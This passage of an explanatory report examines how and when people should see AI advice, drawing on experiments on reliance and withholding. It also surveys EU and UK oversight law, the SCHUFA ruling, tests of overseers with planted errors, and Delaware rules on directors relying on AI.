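People made the AI's confident estimates slightly worse and improved on its uncertain ones, so the best policy was to let the AI decide when its estimate was below 33% or above 69% and leave the rest to people. The shape of *V* also determines whether to hide any of the AI's estimates from the people who decide. If *V* curves upwards, as it did here, precise estimates help more than vague ones on average, so hiding or blurring them does not improve accuracy. In a setting where confident advice made people stop making any effort, *V* could curve downwards,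 and hiding some estimates would then improve accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues then tested five policies in a second experiment. The table adds the AI's accuracy without any people:

| Policy | Right answers |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People decide everything with the estimate | 72.3% |
| People decide everything with one of three estimates (low, middling or high) | 72.5% |
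| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| The AI decides when confident, and people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI decides when confident, and people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

Withholding the AI's estimate lowers accuracy by more than three percentage points when people must make every decision. If the AI can decide the cases it is confident about, withholding its estimate on the rest makes no detectable difference, because an estimate close to 50% gives people very little information.

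People followed the AI too little mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. The researchers estimated that removing that overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting distrust of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. Professional radiologists in the 2023 study showed the opposite pattern, discounting the AI without overrating themselves. Commit-first could make overconfidence worse, because people settle on an answer before they see evidence against it.

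Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that a computer combining people's answers with the AI's estimates in the best possible way would have been right 75.3% of the time, hardly better than the best policy in the table. This suggests that combining people's views with the AI's would gain little. But these people had already seen the AI's estimate, so the calculation does not directly test commit-first.

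A company can use this method where it makes thousands of similar decisions and later learns the right answers, such as whether a customer will pay an invoice. The pump company's committee makes too few decisions to draw such a curve. It can still compare broad groups of decisions, such as equipment renewals and new markets, by checking whether members improve the AI's advice or make it worse in each group.

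### When withholding a better AI does harm

Withholding AI advice reduces accuracy more as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues recalculated their results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access. Sol alone was right 86.4% of the time. If people saw its estimates and made every decision themselves, their predicted accuracy was 83.0%. People without any AI estimate had scored 68.9%, so hiding Sol's estimates would lower accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

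People would still decide 13.9% of the statements under the best policy, but this would raise accuracy only from 86.4% to 86.7%. These predictions assume that people would respond to Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's. The predictions may also understate Sol's ability, because Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of its apparent errors by hand and attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

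Commit-first can do harm in the same way if people cling to their first answers. Suppose a member of the pump company's committee would be right about 70 of 100 proposals alone, the AI is right about 96, and their errors are unrelated. They would disagree on about 32 proposals, and the AI would be right about 29 of those. If the member kept their first answer in half of the disagreements, whoever was right, they would end up right about 83 proposals. Accepting every recommendation would make them right about 96. To do better than that, the member would have to be right in more than half of the disagreements where they kept their first answer.

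*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* combined the results of recent experiments on more than one kind of task and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. If a company knows its AI is better than its managers at a type of decision, and the managers have no information the AI lacks, the company should show them the advice immediately or let the AI decide.

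### Withholding advice at random

A company that always shows AI advice loses track of how well its staff would do without it. Withholding the advice on a random sample of live decisions lets the company keep measuring this, much as the Polish colonoscopy centres could compare days with and without AI. Withholding advice also avoids a weakness of commit-first, where people may put little effort into a first answer if they know advice will follow.

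The cases that managers judge without AI advice have to be chosen at random. If managers chose them, they would probably pick the easy ones, and their unaided results would look too good.

Random withholding suits frequent decisions that are easy to correct, such as setting customers' credit limits. Suppose staff get 90% of these right with AI and 80% without. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the company would need about 200 decisions with AI and 200 without. Withholding advice on 200 decisions would cause about 20 extra mistakes, which may be acceptable for small credit limits that staff can adjust the following month. Random withholding is unsuitable for acquisitions because the extra mistakes would be unacceptable and the company would make too few acquisitions to detect a difference.

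The investment committee can use a safer version. For each of its 100 proposals a year, a lottery picks one of the five members to receive the papers without the AI's advice. All five write down a judgement before the meeting. Everyone sees the advice at the meeting, so the committee still has it when making the final decision. After a year, the auditor has 100 unaided judgements to compare with 400 aided ones.

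If the aided judgements agreed with the AI 90% of the time and the unaided ones 75%, the 15-point gap would have a margin of error of about nine points. The gap would show that the advice was changing members' judgements, but not whether it was improving them. The auditor could check this by comparing both sets of forecasts with the returns on the projects that went ahead.

### A decision table for the committee

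The committee should decide how to treat each type of proposal before any particular one arrives. Otherwise a member could ask to hide the advice whenever it seemed likely to be unwelcome.

| Stakes and reversibility | The AI's record on similar cases | What members know that the AI does not | When to show the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and easy to reverse, such as ordering spare parts | Good | Little | Immediately, or let the AI decide and check a random sample |
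| Low and easy to reverse, such as trying a new packaging supplier | Poor or unknown | Little or much | Not yet; members decide while the auditor logs the AI's answers and compares them |
| High and hard to reverse, such as replacing a furnace | Clearly better than members' | Little | Immediately, with members checking the facts it cites |
| High and hard to reverse, such as a machining line for a familiar customer | Good | Much | After members commit to a judgement |
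| High and hard to reverse, such as a first factory abroad | Too few cases to judge | Much | Questions and sourced facts from the start, but no verdict until members commit |
| High and hard to reverse, such as closing a factory | No right answer to compare with | How they weigh profit against jobs | After members write down that weighting |
| Any stakes, with only minutes to decide | Good | Little | Immediately, as a recommendation |

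If the company does not know which row applies, it can start with commit-first for a year and review the cases where members disagreed with the AI. Where members who kept to their own judgement were usually wrong, it should show the advice earlier. Where they were usually right, as with the customers the manager knew personally, the rule is worth keeping.

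## What the law requires of human oversight

The pump company can decide when its investment committee sees the AI's advice, because European and British rules on human oversight mainly protect individuals from decisions made about them. No law gives anyone the right to have a person read the investment papers for a machining line. If the company used AI to rank applicants for an engineering job, it would already have duties to them under data-protection law. In the European Union (EU), it would have further duties under the AI Act from December 2027.

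### Which decisions the law covers

The AI Act's oversight duties apply to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Data-protection law applies when software makes a significant decision about a person with nobody meaningfully involved. The two overlap, but neither covers everything the other does:

| Decision | High-risk under the AI Act? | Can data-protection rules on automated decisions apply? |
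|---|---|---|
| Which job applicants to interview | Yes | Yes |
| Whether to lend to a person | Yes | Yes |
| What a person pays for life or health insurance | Yes | Yes |
| What a person pays for car insurance | No | Yes |
| Which workers to make redundant | Yes | Yes |
| Whether to buy a competitor, build a factory or raise the price of a pump | No | No |

The AI Act leaves the strategic decision to close a factory to the company, but if the company uses an AI system to score the factory's workers and decide who loses their job, that system is high-risk. Other laws may restrict strategic decisions, as competition law does with prices, but they generally do not set how carefully executives must check AI advice.

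Under draft guidelines the European Commission published in 2026, a company cannot take an AI system off the high-risk list by having a person make the final decision. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, writes that a recruitment tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, even when a human decides. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that this is because human involvement does not change what the system is for.

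One duty in the AI Act does apply to the investment committee. Article 4 requires every company that provides or uses AI at work to support its staff's "AI literacy", whatever they use the AI for. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) softened this duty in July 2026, so companies must take measures to develop AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A short course on chatbots would probably do much to meet the duty, although training did not reliably stop people from accepting wrong advice in the experiments on physicians and consultants.

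### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it in its work. Article 14 mostly concerns providers. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable the people who oversee the system to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

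- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

The second item names automation bias and highlights the risk for systems that give people information or recommendations for a decision. But the provider only has to enable overseers to be aware of the bias. In the experiment with images of tissue samples, most people noticed that the AI made errors but still followed much of its bad advice. A company could therefore have overseers who know about automation bias and still accept most of the system's mistakes. Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, but it does not set a share of errors that overseers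 have to catch.

The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. This is close to a second opinion, although the article allows both people to see the AI's answer.

Companies that buy AI systems will mostly be deployers. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them, and companies must tell individuals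 when such a system makes or assists decisions about them. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in existing EU financial law. American regulators have similarly long expected banks to challenge their own models.

Article 26 does not mention automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier call the division of responsibility for mitigating it asymmetric. The provider has to make overseers aware of the bias, but the deployer chooses who they are, how many cases they handle and whether disagreeing with the AI reduces their bonuses. Those choices probably affect over-reliance more than a warning on the screen does. If regulators interpret Article 26's requirements for competence, authority and support broadly, they could cover some of those choices.

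Deployers must also keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months. These logs would help an auditor see what the AI recommended, but Article 26 does not require the company to record what the overseer thought before seeing the recommendation, and nobody can calculate a reliance level without that record. Six months is also too short to learn whether a borrower repaid a five-year loan, so a lender that wants to check its overseers' judgement will have to keep the records longer, within the limits of data-protection law.

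### When the AI Act's duties start

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from:

- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit assessment
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU product-safety law, such as medical devices

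If a provider put a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. An employer could use a recruitment tool from 2026 for years without having to meet Article 14 or 26 if the tool's design stays much the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. AI products change often, so few may stay exempt for long. A company should ask its supplier whether an update counts as a significant change.

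### SCHUFA and scores that others rely on

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions the person consents to and decisions necessary for a contract. Because the right covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, companies can seemingly avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

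The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made that harder in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and sells them to banks and other businesses. A woman who was refused a loan after a poor score asked SCHUFA for information about her data, and the dispute reached the court. SCHUFA argued that it had not made any decision, because any harm to her came from the independent decision of whoever used the score, according to the National Law Review's *CJEU Rules GDPR Prohibition on Automated Decision-Making Applies to Credit Scoring*.

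The CJEU disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the CJEU relied on the German court's account that, in practice, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The CJEU did not settle the woman's case, and the German court still had to decide whether national law contained a valid exception, according to the CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023).

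Under the judgment, a score's influence on a decision matters legally whether or not following the score is sensible. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a poor score may be relying on it appropriately, if the score is accurate and the file contains little else, but it would still be drawing strongly on the score. Over-reliance and solely automated decision-making are therefore separate problems, and fixing one does not necessarily fix the other.

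A high refusal rate also does not prove that the score determined the outcome. Suppose a bank refuses 96% of applicants with poor scores. Its staff might have refused most of them anyway after reading about their missed payments. The bank could find out by removing the scores from a random sample of these applicants' old applications and giving them to staff who had not seen them. If the staff refused 94%, the score was making little difference. If they refused 60%, the score was changing the outcome in about a third of cases. A court might not accept such a test as a defence, but the bank would learn how much its staff contribute.

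### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

Britain has relaxed its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a framework built on safeguards. Companies can make significant decisions automatically in more circumstances, but they have to tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, contest the result and obtain human intervention.

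These rules apply only if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data-protection regulator, says in *Meaningful human involvement* that a token gesture or rubber stamp does not count as meaningful. The reviewer must have real influence before the decision takes effect, and the authority, discretion and competence to change it. The ICO published more detailed draft guidance in March 2026 and plans to use it as a basis for a statutory code of practice.

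The human also has to be involved at the right point. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), part of the draft guidance, warns that companies can get this wrong if they misidentify the decision. Suppose software rejects 900 of 1,000 job applicants and a recruiter carefully reads the other 100 applications. The recruiter is meaningfully involved in choosing whom to hire, but nobody is involved in the 900 rejections, and an audit of the recruiter's work alone would not reveal this.

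Inadequate human review seems to be common in hiring. Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* summarises an ICO report on recruitment, which found that many organisations claimed to include human review but often carried it out inconsistently or superficially. Several employers did not realise, or did not acknowledge, that they were making solely automated decisions, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The maximum fine for breaking the rules is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

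The ICO expects reviewers to have the power to change a decision and to take an active part in making it. Active involvement is harder to establish. A recruiter with the authority and competence to overrule the AI may still spend only four seconds on each file, while one who reads every file may be fully involved and agree with the AI every time. To tell the difference, a company will need to combine time records with other evidence, such as whether the recruiter notices planted errors.

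### Checklists against tests

Regulators will have to decide what evidence of effective oversight to accept. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two extremes. At one, an auditor could use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has received training, knows about the tendency to trust AI too much and has a stop button. At the other, researchers could watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect wrong outputs and override them correctly.

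Checklists take little effort, and every company can answer the same questions. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with an Italian bank to turn the AI Act's requirements for providers into guiding questions for recruitment systems, but left empirical evaluation for later work. However, a company can pass a checklist even if its oversight is ineffective. The physicians in the Pakistani trial would have met the items on training and awareness, but planted errors still lowered their scores.

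A test would have revealed this, but Langer and colleagues warn that testing requires time and expertise in studying people. Results from one workplace may not apply to another, and nobody has established how often a company should repeat a test after updating the AI or changing staff. Small businesses would find testing hardest. Langer and colleagues also note that some requirements, such as fairness, have no single right answer to test against.

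Suppose a regulator required companies to prove that their overseers catch more than 80% of planted errors. By a rough calculation, a company whose overseers actually catch 90% would need about 110 planted errors to have a good chance of passing. With one planted error in every 25 files, the overseers would have to review about 2,750 files. A large bank could do this within weeks, but a company that hires 20 people a year could never do so.

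Companies could also pass a test by planting errors that are easy to spot, just as airport screeners scored better when their test included very simple bags. A regulator would therefore need to supply or approve the errors. It would also need to count how often staff reject sound advice.

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has suggested a form of testing that individual companies could manage. Its non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025) recommends that providers build a "forced error" mode into their AI systems, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs. Deployers would use it before launch and in training to see whether staff notice the errors. In one of the guideline's examples, the system proposes an unsuitable dose of insulin, and the doctor has to mark it as wrong and enter the correct one.

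AESIA would allow this mode only in test environments, because a forced error in live use could cause harm. That is a sensible precaution with insulin, but it makes the exercise more like a decision drill than a planted-error test. A good result would therefore not show that staff notice errors in their ordinary work.

Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first, then a test if the checklist does not give a clear enough answer. A company with immaculate paperwork and inattentive staff could then go untested. It would be better to decide who runs tests by the volume and stakes of their decisions. Every deployer could complete the checklist, and those that make thousands of decisions about individuals each year would also run tests. Langer and colleagues warn that without a testable standard, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify whatever it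 had done as the best available option.

### Whether nominal oversight serves as cover

Some critics think weak oversight requirements are worse than none. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. They argue that the phrase reassures people without explaining what the human does or whether the human's involvement helps. They draw on the researcher Ben Green, who wrote that policies requiring human oversight let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result".

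The criticism that the law encourages token human review applies most strongly to the European rule on solely automated decisions. A company may escape the rule by adding a reviewer, so it has a reason to add one even if the reviewer changes nothing. The person affected then loses the rule's protection and gains very little. The AI Act creates less of this incentive because a system remains high-risk with or without a reviewer. The British requirement for meaningful involvement and the SCHUFA judgment in the EU also make token review less useful as a defence.

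Wilson and colleagues' paper is an argument about language and does not measure how often companies use oversight as cover. The ICO's findings on recruitment show that superficial review is common, but some of those employers apparently did not know their decisions were automated. That suggests carelessness more than deceit, though applicants were no better protected either way. To rebut the charge of using oversight as cover, a company could publish the errors its reviewers caught and the number they had the chance to catch.

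### Directors who rely on AI advice

Company law applies to strategic decisions, but it governs how directors behave and seldom addresses the software they use. Delaware law matters most in the United States because so many large companies are incorporated there. Delaware courts generally do not second-guess a business decision that directors made in good faith, with reasonable care and without a conflict of interest.

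Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law gives further protection to directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on information from its officers, employees and board committees. The protection also covers advice from "any other person", if the company chose that person with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe that the matter is within the person's professional or expert competence.

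The protection has limits. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), directors approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting and a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, who had not read the merger agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the law protects "good faith, not blind, reliance" and that the directors had not informed themselves properly. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a case about a severance payment at Disney, the same court listed ways shareholders could overcome the protection, such as showing that the directors did not really rely on the expert, or that an issue was so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent whatever the expert had advised.

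Section 141(e) does not mention AI, so lawyers can dispute whether it covers a chatbot's advice. The wording makes coverage harder to argue, because a chatbot is not a person and has no professional qualifications. A lawyer defending the directors might reply that the company that built the system is a legal person with relevant expertise, and that the board chose it carefully. That argument is easier to make for a specialist forecasting system with a known record than for a general chatbot that a director consulted shortly before a meeting.

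Directors are in a stronger legal position if an officer or outside adviser checks the AI's analysis and presents it as their own work, since the statute clearly covers reports from such people. But if the finance director forwards the AI's forecast under her name without checking it, directors who know this would struggle to claim that they relied on her expertise. They can protect themselves by asking which parts came from AI, what she checked and where she disagreed, and by having the answers recorded in the minutes.

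The statute protects directors acting as board members, so it would not obviously help a chief executive who follows a chatbot's plan while running the business. It also does not excuse a company that breaks a contract, as Krafton did.

Tests of over-reliance could help or harm directors in court. A board that had tested its AI system and its own members could show that it took care. If members missed half of the planted errors and the board did nothing, shareholders could use the same results to show that the directors knew their checks were weak. Before it commissions the first test, a board should therefore decide who will act on poor results.
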